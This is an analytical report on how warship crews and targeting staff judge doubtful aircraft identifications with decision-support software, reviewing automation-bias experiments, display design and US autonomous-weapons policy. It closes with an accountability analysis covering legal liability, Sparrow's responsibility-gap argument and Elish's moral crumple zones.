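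The basis for assessment is the part most relevant to doubtful identifications. An officer who suspects a track is a threat can see the evidence for and against that view and the assumptions it requires, such as that the aircraft is carrying a weapon. With the assumptions on the screen, the officer can try to check them, for instance by sending a friendly aircraft to look.

### Eight crews, with and without the aid

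Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype on eight expert teams, focusing on the captain and the tactical action officer, who works with the captain to fight the ship. Each team ran four scenarios in a balanced order, two with its usual displays alone and two with the prototype added. This allowed each team to be compared with itself, which matters with so few teams.

At set moments, the researchers asked the officers which tracks mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Teams using the prototype named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario. Late in the scenario the prototype made no difference, perhaps because the important tracks had become obvious by then. These teams were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they spent less time reading sensor data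 to each other.

Other results did not improve. With the aid, the teams did not warn more aircraft or aim radar at more of them as a signal. They discussed a track's likely intentions as often as before. They still had to ask where tracks were on the map, because the prototype was not linked to it, and they asked slightly more often which track an order referred to. Several experts argued that the number of warnings was a poor measure, since a captain who understands the situation may have good reason not to provoke an aircraft. This is plausible, but they made the argument after seeing the result.

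More seriously, none of the reported measures counted attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, the problem that had led to the programme. The researchers counted the threats that crews noticed and the defensive actions they took, and a crew could do well on defensive actions by treating every track as an attacker. The officers rated the basis for assessment highly as a way to avoid such attacks, but this was only their opinion. Morrison and colleagues also lacked the resources to test each part separately. They dropped the coloured squares from the next version because officers disliked them and did not use them as intended.

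Observers noted once a minute what the officers were looking at. The officers were using the prototype in 66 percent of these checks, mostly its upper half. That half held the summary, the history and the response manager, and the evidence for and against an identity was in the lower half.

### Slower but better

The programme's final experiment, described in *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002), tested the display combined with training on 96 naval officers in sixteen teams of six. Eight teams used ordinary simulator displays. In the other eight, the captain and the tactical action officer also had the experimental display, and the whole team had lessons in decision-making and teamwork. All the teams then went through four half-hour scenarios.

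Two raters, who did not know which teams had received help, scored how accurately and promptly each team detected aircraft and responded to them. The officers rated their own workload. Johnston and colleagues put both measures on a common scale, subtracted workload from performance and divided the difference by the square root of two. A positive result means that a team performed better than expected from its reported workload.

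The two officers in command averaged +0.20 with the display and training and −0.32 without them. The other four members of each team, who had the training but not the display, showed no such benefit (−0.05 against +0.08). The trained teams did exchange information better, communicate more clearly and show more leadership. They also seemed to help each other more, but that difference was not statistically significant.

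Aided and unaided teams scored almost the same on correct actions taken on time. On correct but late actions, the aided teams scored +0.14 and the unaided teams −0.18. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the aided teams were more deliberate, taking longer and deciding better without feeling more burdened. The statistical support is thin, because the difference was significant only in a one-sided follow-up test. In air defence, a late correct action is also useful only if it comes before the missile arrives.

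The experiment cannot separate the effects of the display from those of the training, and the researchers could not assign officers to the two groups at random. Together, the TADMUS experiments give fair evidence that such an aid helps commanders notice and respond to threats, but much weaker evidence that it prevents mistaken attacks.

### When the adviser is wrong

To measure automation bias, experimenters have to give people bad advice on purpose. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) did this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from a 2022 survey in nine countries.

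Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and used the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

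In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. The denominators of those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusted for differences such as skill at the task, the estimates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. Training may explain the gap, but the cadets also volunteered for the study and took it three years after the public did.

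Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite error, "algorithm aversion", which is rejecting a machine's correct advice. The rate was far higher, at 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. But the study counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. The design would have given cadets about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, and the percentages are based on 516, so they seem to include rounds in which the correct advice matched the cadet's existing answer. Cadets were right 77 percent of the time in practice, so many of these apparent rejections were probably agreement. The study is therefore weaker evidence about rejecting good advice than about following bad advice.

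The paper's historical example of aversion is also doubtful. It states that the *Vincennes* crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of the Iranian airliner as civilian, but Aegis had made no such identification.

In two earlier experiments, people were much easier to sway. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants eight images in quick succession, each marked with an enemy or a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, participants could change their answer. They then decided whether to fire a simulated missile.

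In two experiments, one in a laboratory with 135 participants and one online with 423, a robot gave random opinions on people's identifications. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67 percent of the time online. After it disagreed, their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online, although the robot had told them that it could make mistakes. Making it look less human hardly helped, since people still reversed their identification 65 percent of the time when a plain machine disagreed with them in a text box.

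The task probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Kahn's participants could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook's had only a fading memory of a symbol. People who deferred to the robot had been less sure of their first answer than those who did not. Holbrook's experiments did not require participants to be soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not resemble real military identification. But an operator who sees a recommendation without the evidence behind it is in much the same position as those participants.

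*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which people approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The difference was largest when many civilians might die, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no automation bias.

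His essay gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the gap. The comparison also measures only whether people trust machines more than human analysts, so someone who approved every request from both would show no bias. Still, the result is evidence against the common assumption that people defer to a machine because it is a machine. The cadets in Kahn's study were also about as likely to change their minds for a human adviser as for an AI.

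### Features for doubtful identifications

The experiments bear on several features that designers could add to a display, though seldom directly.

A track could keep the label "unknown" until somebody enters new evidence, so that an approaching deadline or a repeated report could not change it to "hostile". The TADMUS display allowed "unknown" as an assessment but did not require new evidence to change it. Kahn and Holbrook both made people choose between two answers, so their results cannot show how often people would use a third. The simulator crews' habit of clinging to first impressions supports the idea, but it also suggests that a crew could cling to "unknown" after good evidence of an attack had arrived.

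The display could also show the age and source of each piece of data. The TADMUS designers showed how long ago an alert had occurred instead of the clock time, because officers cared about its age. Nobody in the programme tested this feature by itself. Shereshevsky's result suggests that details about the intelligence affect decisions, but in his experiment more detail led to more approvals of the machine's targets, which were not necessarily better decisions.

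**Equipment faults** should appear next to the evidence they affect. The second TADMUS prototype would have removed a broken weapon from the captain's list of options, and a display could treat a broken IFF interrogator likewise. There is some evidence that trained people respond to information about reliability. Kahn's cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing, while the young people in the public sample made almost no distinction. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, and participants were given a sentence about testing rather than a live fault warning.

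Showing contrary evidence beside a recommendation has the most support. The officers rated it favourably, and Hutchins and colleagues cite a study in which army intelligence analysts were less prone to favour evidence for their existing beliefs when a display made their uncertainty about enemy positions explicit. The officers in the TADMUS experiment found a list of contrary evidence most useful when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. The list should therefore be short and close to the part of the screen they look at most.

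**Recording the person's judgement first** is a popular proposal, but Holbrook's results show that it is not enough. His participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. Kahn's participants also all answered first, so neither study shows whether people would have done worse if they had seen the advice first. The record is still useful, because an investigator can later count how often the software changed someone's mind and how often the change was right.

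An **independent second review** should catch errors that the first reviewer missed, but none of these experiments tested one. The second reviewer needs different evidence from the first and should not see the first reviewer's answer. Even separate reviewers may share a bias if they have worked with the same software. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, which reports three non-military experiments, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same kind of error after the researchers removed it.

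The remaining two features prevent or end an attack. A **block** prevents an attack when the last verification is out of date, as an expiry date on target-list entries would. Unlike a warning, it works even if nobody reads it, but it fails if staff can clear it by typing a new date. A **fast stop** is a single control that ends an attack on one track only. Several people should be able to use it, and it should show whether a missile is already in flight and can still be stopped. Neither the TADMUS experiments nor the later studies tested these features, so the case for both rests on past accidents and on reasoning.

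### Time, warnings and the queue

One objection to adding checks is that a crew under attack has no time for them. The rules of engagement (ROE) can already use up much of the time available. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith) gives the example of a ship in the Persian Gulf whose ROE require the crew to confirm that an approaching aircraft has left its own country's airspace before they warn it. By then, the aircraft may be close enough to fire, and a further check could leave the crew no chance to defend themselves.

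Some of these features take more of the crew's time than others. Showing the age of data or a fault in the IFF requires no action from the crew. Recording a judgement takes a few seconds. A second review may take minutes, but another ship can begin it when the track first appears, while the crew carries on. It makes sense to require every check where no attack is imminent, as with most buildings on a target list, and to let a crew skip the slow ones in self-defence.

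People also learn to click through warnings, especially if most are false. The TADMUS officers rated the text-based alerts list as one of the harder parts to use, and before the strike on Minab, officials reportedly skipped warnings that old intelligence needed re-verifying. Designers can issue fewer warnings and reserve blocks for the few conditions that should stop an attack. But an organisation in a hurry can also override a block, which leaves the decision to whoever may grant exceptions.

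Workload is the hardest objection to answer. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that, with the Maven system, an American corps used 20 people for targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. The remaining staff may have more time to think if the software took over only filing and copying, but they may have none if it also took over checking. A person who reviews 300 cases an hour has 12 seconds for each. Spending three minutes on each case would take 15 people to review the same number in an hour.

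Early reports suggested that operators of Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to recommend targets, had only seconds for each decision. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong and point instead to the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. If they are right, giving operators more time would not have corrected the main fault.

Shereshevsky argues that AI can weaken restraint even if every target is lawful. He imagines human analysts who find a hundred targets in a year and an AI system that finds fifty in a day. Armies have never had to attack everything they lawfully could, and part of their restraint came from not having enough targets ready. Reviewing only whether each case meets the standard will not restore that restraint. War on the Rocks (2026) likewise blames institutions more than software, arguing that in a force that rewards speed and volume, options will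 narrow before a commander notices there was a choice.

A commander can limit approvals to the cases that reviewers have time to examine properly. If they can examine only 20 of 300 cases in an hour, the other 280 stay unapproved until someone reaches them. That delay is tolerable in a planned campaign, but the commander of a ship facing 30 missiles has no time for it and has to decide beforehand which tracks the software may handle without review.

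### One track on such a display

Suppose a warship near a busy strait detects an aircraft 50 nautical miles away, flying towards it at 420 knots, or 7 miles a minute. The captain has decided that if the aircraft is attacking, the ship must fire on it before it comes within 12 miles. That leaves almost five and a half minutes to judge whether it is attacking.

| Time | Distance | Altitude | What happens |
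|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 50 miles | 14,000 ft | The operator examines the new track and labels it unknown |
| 1:00 | 43 miles | 14,000 ft | The operator records "probably an airliner"; the software then proposes "suspect", at 70 percent |
| 2:00 | 36 miles | 14,000 ft | The crew calls the aircraft on the civil frequency and asks another ship to identify it |
| 3:00 | 29 miles | 12,500 ft | The aircraft begins to descend |
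| 4:00 | 22 miles | 11,000 ft | The other ship replies; the operator changes the label to neutral |

At one minute, the display lists three reasons for suspicion: the aircraft is heading for the ship, has not answered IFF and matches no scheduled flight. But it is also flying at a steady height and is not using a fighter's radar. The display also shows that the ship's IFF failed its last self-test and that its list of flights is 40 minutes old, so the missing reply and the missing flight are weak evidence against the aircraft. The software still counts both, so it proposes "suspect". The operator can see this and keeps the label at "unknown".

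Until someone updates the list, the block now prevents anyone from labelling the track hostile on the grounds that it matches no flight, but it does not prevent the captain from firing in self-defence.

The request to the other ship includes the aircraft's position but not the software's assessment. While the crew waits, the track history shows the aircraft starting to descend at 1,500 feet a minute. That rate is normal for an airliner approaching an airport but also possible for an attacker, so the label stays the same. The other ship, whose IFF works, has received a civil code from the aircraft, and its newer list shows a delayed flight with that code due to land nearby. Recording the operator's judgement took a few seconds, and the second review took two minutes, during which the crew could still prepare to defend the ship.

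If no reply had come, the aircraft would have reached the 12-mile line still unknown, descending and on course for the ship. The display would have removed two misleading reasons to fire, but the captain would still have had to judge whether the aircraft meant to attack. If the captain had fired and the reply had arrived seconds later, the officer who received it could have used the fast stop on that track alone, if the missile was a type the ship could call off after launch.

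## Who answers for a doubtful identification

Suppose the captain in the last example had fired and the aircraft had been the delayed airliner. People would demand "accountability", a word that covers at least four things. The captain had the authority to decide. Several people, including whoever maintained the ship's faulty IFF, would have a duty to explain what they did. A court or the navy might punish somebody. The state that owns the ship might owe the victims' families reparation, even if nobody on the ship had committed a crime.

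### What a person must have known

| | What the person must have known | What the person must have been able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to decide | The evidence, its weaknesses and the rule in force | Refuse, in time for the refusal to count |
| Duty to explain | What they saw and why they acted | Reconstruct it, from memory or a record |
| Liability to punishment | For a war crime, usually that they were attacking civilians; for a breach of discipline, what a careful person would have known | Act differently |
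| The state's responsibility | No single person need have known anything; the question is what the state's agents should have foreseen | Prevent the harm, through any of those agents |

The first row describes what real authority takes. Somebody can hold the formal authority without the knowledge, as the Patriot crews did in 2003.

A good guide to punishment and state responsibility is Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), a study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. A conviction for a war crime requires a serious violation of the law of armed conflict, a guilty state of mind, and a recognised form of involvement, such as committing, ordering or assisting the crime. The captain believed the airliner was attacking, so he did not intend to kill civilians. In peacetime there could be no war crime, and he would face ordinary criminal or military law.

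Autonomous weapons make this kind of case more common. Hardly anyone would program a weapon to hit civilians, so when a weapon does hit them, the fault is more likely a failure to take precautions. Boulanin and colleagues point out that the Geneva treaties do not clearly make that failure a war crime, although it can form part of one under the Rome Statute. Lawyers also disagree about whether a "wilful" attack includes a reckless or negligent one. A commander who set broad missile criteria beneath a busy air route, knowing the danger, could be liable if "wilful" includes recklessness, but probably not otherwise. Under military discipline, however, negligence alone can amount to dereliction of duty.

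A state is responsible when its agents breach its obligations and no recognised excuse applies. It must then stop the breach, offer assurances against repetition where needed, and make full reparation. Nobody has to prove what the captain intended. The state is normally responsible for harm its agents could reasonably have foreseen, whether they overlooked or ignored it, but may not be responsible for a true accident. A state might therefore plead an unforeseen event beyond its control. That excuse fails if the state helped to cause the event, and the state would have trouble using it if the ship's self-test had reported the broken IFF.

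### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, sets American policy on who must stay in charge of such weapons. Designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association observed that neither version explains "appropriate levels". According to CNAS (2023), the think tank that published Hawley's Patriot report, the phrase has been central to the American position at the UN.

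The vagueness is partly sensible, because a ship facing thirty missiles and a drone looking for trucks need different supervision. But the phrase does not specify how sure a captain should be before firing. It is also a rule about design, so a crew may exercise no judgement even when its system allows it. The judgement does not have to concern each target either, since the directive permits autonomous weapons.

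The directive's more detailed requirements are stronger. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask the operator for more input. The display must give "transparent feedback on system status", which the crew of the *Gettysburg* badly needed. But the directive sets no minimum certainty for an identification. Minimising failures means reducing mistaken attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and the directive leaves others to decide what is acceptable.

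The directive binds the whole Defense Department but no one else. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that it does not cover the CIA, which has played an active role in armed drone operations, and that the United States has no government-wide policy. The directive also excludes mines, cyber operations, unarmed platforms and munitions that an operator guides by hand.

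#### The exemption for air defence

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the forces can use them. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets". The deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

The directive exempts some weapons from its most searching check, the review by senior officials. One exemption covers weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment and an operator can intervene. Aegis and Patriot, in their automatic modes, appear to fit that description. The exemption therefore appears to cover the systems with the fullest public record of shooting down the wrong aircraft. One reason for it is that their crews have the least time to react and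 the most to lose. The rules on testing, training and displays still apply to these weapons, but senior officials do not have to review the risks to airliners and friendly jets.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt too. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* adds that some weapons capable of full autonomy count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. An order could therefore remove the operator from target selection without any change to the machine, but the directive forbids commanders to use a weapon this way without the approval required for an autonomous weapon.

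#### Whether it reaches Maven

The directive does not apply to "systems that are not weapon systems", which most likely excludes software that proposes targets to planners, such as Maven. The boundary is odd because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators and ranking them. The directive covers these functions when they are part of a weapon, but probably not when they run on a planner's computer and the weapon receives only coordinates. At Minab, the directive's testing rules could have applied to the missile but not to the software that recommended the school.

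*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating the chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would extend the requirements on testing and displays to decision-support systems. That alone would not have corrected a database entry unless the tests covered the data as well as the program.

#### The 2026 revision

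On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risk that a rapid revision posed to American and allied troops. He asked what would offset that risk if the new text shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

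The directive will soon matter to more units. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and other uncrewed weapons to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

### Foresee, administer, trace

Boulanin and colleagues set three conditions for using an autonomous weapon lawfully. People must be able to reliably foresee its effects, administer it while it operates, and trace its actions back to the people responsible.

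The directive covers much of the same ground as SIPRI's conditions. Its testing rules help users foresee a weapon's effects, and its limits on time and area help them administer its operation. It is weaker on tracing responsibility. Technology and data must be "auditable", but an audit can show what the software did without showing who chose its settings. SIPRI's conditions also cover the weapon's surroundings. Even a well-tested weapon can be unlawful to use in a place too unpredictable for its user to foresee the effects, which is a serious difficulty in mixed airspace.

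Neither document settles whether the law requires human judgement for its own sake. Boulanin and colleagues describe two views. One is that the law regulates only effects, so a force may use any mixture of people and machines that avoids unlawful harm. The other is that people must make certain evaluations themselves, even if a machine has a better record. The United States avoids choosing between them by requiring "appropriate" human judgement.

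### Geneva, Shenzhen and a contract

UN talks have moved slowly on the same question. In 2019 the states agreed on eleven guiding principles, one of which is that accountability cannot pass to machines. Before the November 2026 Geneva conference, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. The UN secretary-general had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding. The conference works by consensus, so any country can block a stronger text.

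Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, 2026). No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

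Even a written promise of human involvement would require little. People were involved in the decisions to fire on Iran Air 655, the Tornado and the jets targeted by the *Gettysburg*, and apparently in approving the strike on Minab. A useful agreement would have to specify what the people involved must know and how they can refuse.

The Pentagon had a narrower dispute about limits with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that on 9 January 2026 Hegseth told his department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon rejected those terms on 27 February, and the Arms Control Association describes the Pentagon's measures against the company in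 February and March as "unprecedented coercive actions". Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) describes the rejection as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

That inference goes further than the facts. A government can object to a supplier deciding which lawful operations it may carry out, even if it has no plans to build the weapon in question. A company may doubt that its model is reliable enough for the job. The Pentagon can also waive or rewrite its own directive, but it cannot change a contract alone. The disputed limit on weapons would have made little difference in a case like Minab. Claude was in use inside Maven when the war with Iran began the next day, but a ban on fully autonomous weapons does not cover software whose recommendations people approve.

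### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Some philosophers think that no allocation of duties can solve the problem for a sufficiently autonomous weapon. Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of this "responsibility gap" argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they could foresee or control.
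3. The designers of a highly autonomous weapon cannot foresee or control its particular choices.
4. The officer who sends it out cannot do so either.
5. The machine cannot bear responsibility, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
6. Nobody can therefore justly answer for the deaths it causes, so it is wrong to use it.

In a passage that Boulanin and colleagues quote, Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

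The third and fourth premises are the weakest when applied to the systems in this report. Nobody foresaw that Patriot would classify that Tornado as a missile, but anyone who compared Patriot's criteria with the flight path of a landing jet could have foreseen an error of that kind. Similarly, the developers of a learned classifier whose accuracy collapses in new surroundings can measure how often it fails and tell the buyer, even though they can't predict which vehicle it will get wrong. People are routinely held responsible for taking a known risk, even when they didn't know who would be hurt.

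The first premise can also be disputed. A shell with an undetectable defect may kill a bystander through nobody's fault. Few people conclude from this that all shells are immoral, though they do expect an inquiry and perhaps compensation. The part of the argument that remains is mostly the legal problem described earlier, that carelessness with an autonomous weapon may not fit the definition of any war crime. The argument also applies to weapons that are not fully autonomous. An operator who approves a recommendation without seeing the evidence has little more foresight or control than an officer who launches a machine, so keeping a person in the process does not by itself ensure that someone can be held responsible.

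The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish identified nearly the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), that the wrong person, or only one of several responsible, answers for an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure over which that person had little control, and this protects the system and the organisations behind it.

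In 2003 an officer told Patriot batteries to bring their launchers to ready, and an Army board later wanted him reprimanded for not aborting missiles that had only seconds to fly. The finding against the *Gettysburg*'s captain is a mixed case, because the IFF fault extended beyond his ship but he could have learned that his own equipment was failing. Operators should answer for a mistaken identification only if they could have obtained the right information and had time to use it. Otherwise, the inquiry should look at whoever designed the display, set the criteria or decided to deploy the system with a known fault.

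### Duties assigned in advance

The usual reply to Sparrow is that armed forces can assign each person's duties before a weapon is used. Schulzke (2013) argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that a military hierarchy already divides responsibility between levels, so creators, commanders and civilian leaders can each answer for their part. A developer can have a duty to report the conditions in which a classifier fails, a reviewer to reject a system tested only in empty airspace, and a commander not to use it above an air route. Anyone who neglects such a duty can be held responsible for that neglect without proof that they intended or foresaw the particular death.

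This works well when one duty has clearly been neglected, but less well when everyone relies on someone else, as the people who approved the Minab target may have done. Boulanin and colleagues warn that the lawyers who review a new weapon and those who advise on its use may each leave it to the other to address a risk. Developers are also hard to prosecute for war crimes, because they may do their work years before a conflict and rarely have criminal intent.

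Some legal scholars propose strict liability for harm that is nobody's fault, so that the state would compensate victims whether or not anyone had been careless. This would also give states a reason to keep unpredictable weapons out of crowded places. It would not punish anyone, but that is a defect only if one thinks someone must be held to blame for every wrongful death.

### What this requires for an ambiguous track

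Duties assigned in advance for dealing with an unidentified aircraft have an effect only if five things are in place. Engineers can build only parts of each.

| Requirement | What a design can supply | What law or command practice must supply |
|---|---|---|
| A named decision-maker | A display showing who is deciding on each track | Orders giving the decision to one person |
| A stated standard of certainty | A threshold that the software applies consistently | The choice of threshold, within legal limits |
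| Authority and time to refuse | A refusal control as quick as the approval control | Enough staff, and protection for reasonable refusals |
| A record of what was shown | Automatic storage of screens, settings and actions | Rules on who keeps the record and who may see it |
| Publication of findings | Files that investigators can release in part | A deadline, and an investigator outside the chain of command |

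The officer named on the screen may not be the person who decides. Suppose an aircraft flies at 250 metres a second and the crew must decide while it is between 60 and 20 kilometres away, which gives them 160 seconds. If eight unknown aircraft arrive together and one officer decides on all of them, that leaves 20 seconds each, which may be too little to examine the evidence. If the officer cannot get to a track in time, the real decision-maker is the commander who chose beforehand what the system would do with it. The orders should therefore name both people. For a building, they should also name whoever last confirmed its use, because the officer who approves the strike may never see the evidence for that use.

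The standard of certainty should be on file with its date, its author and the situation it was meant for. It need not be a number, but "be reasonably sure" gives an investigator little to compare a decision with. A written standard also protects people who hold fire. A captain has followed orders if he refuses to shoot at a track because its identification falls short of the standard, even if his ship is then hit. If the navy punishes him anyway, other captains will learn to fire on doubtful tracks, and no software can prevent that.

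The record has to include what each person could see at the time. The *Vincennes* tapes did not show what the captain and his senior advisers could see. Boulanin and colleagues suggest an electronic paper trail for the chain of decisions and a "black box" for sensor data, communications and decisions. For a doubtful identification, the record should also include the software version, the thresholds and who set them, the age of each piece of evidence, and any equipment fault displayed at the time. It should cover refusals to fire as well as launches, so that investigators can tell how often people corrected the machine.

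A record can also count unfairly against the operator. A log that shows a warning on the screen at 10:22 seems to prove that the operator knew of it, even if thirty other warnings appeared in the same minute. Storing the whole screen, not just the relevant message, makes it easier to tell when that inference is unfair.

Publication depends almost entirely on governments. Without a legal duty to publish, the organisation that made the mistake usually decides how much others learn about it. Armed forces have reasons for secrecy, because an enemy who knew the threshold could fly just below it. But they can withhold the figures and still publish the sequence of events, the cause, and which duty somebody neglected. The Pentagon has often disclosed less. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that, after the 2023 revision of the directive,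 officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons were going through the senior review. The review of the Minab strike was also still unpublished in late October 2026.
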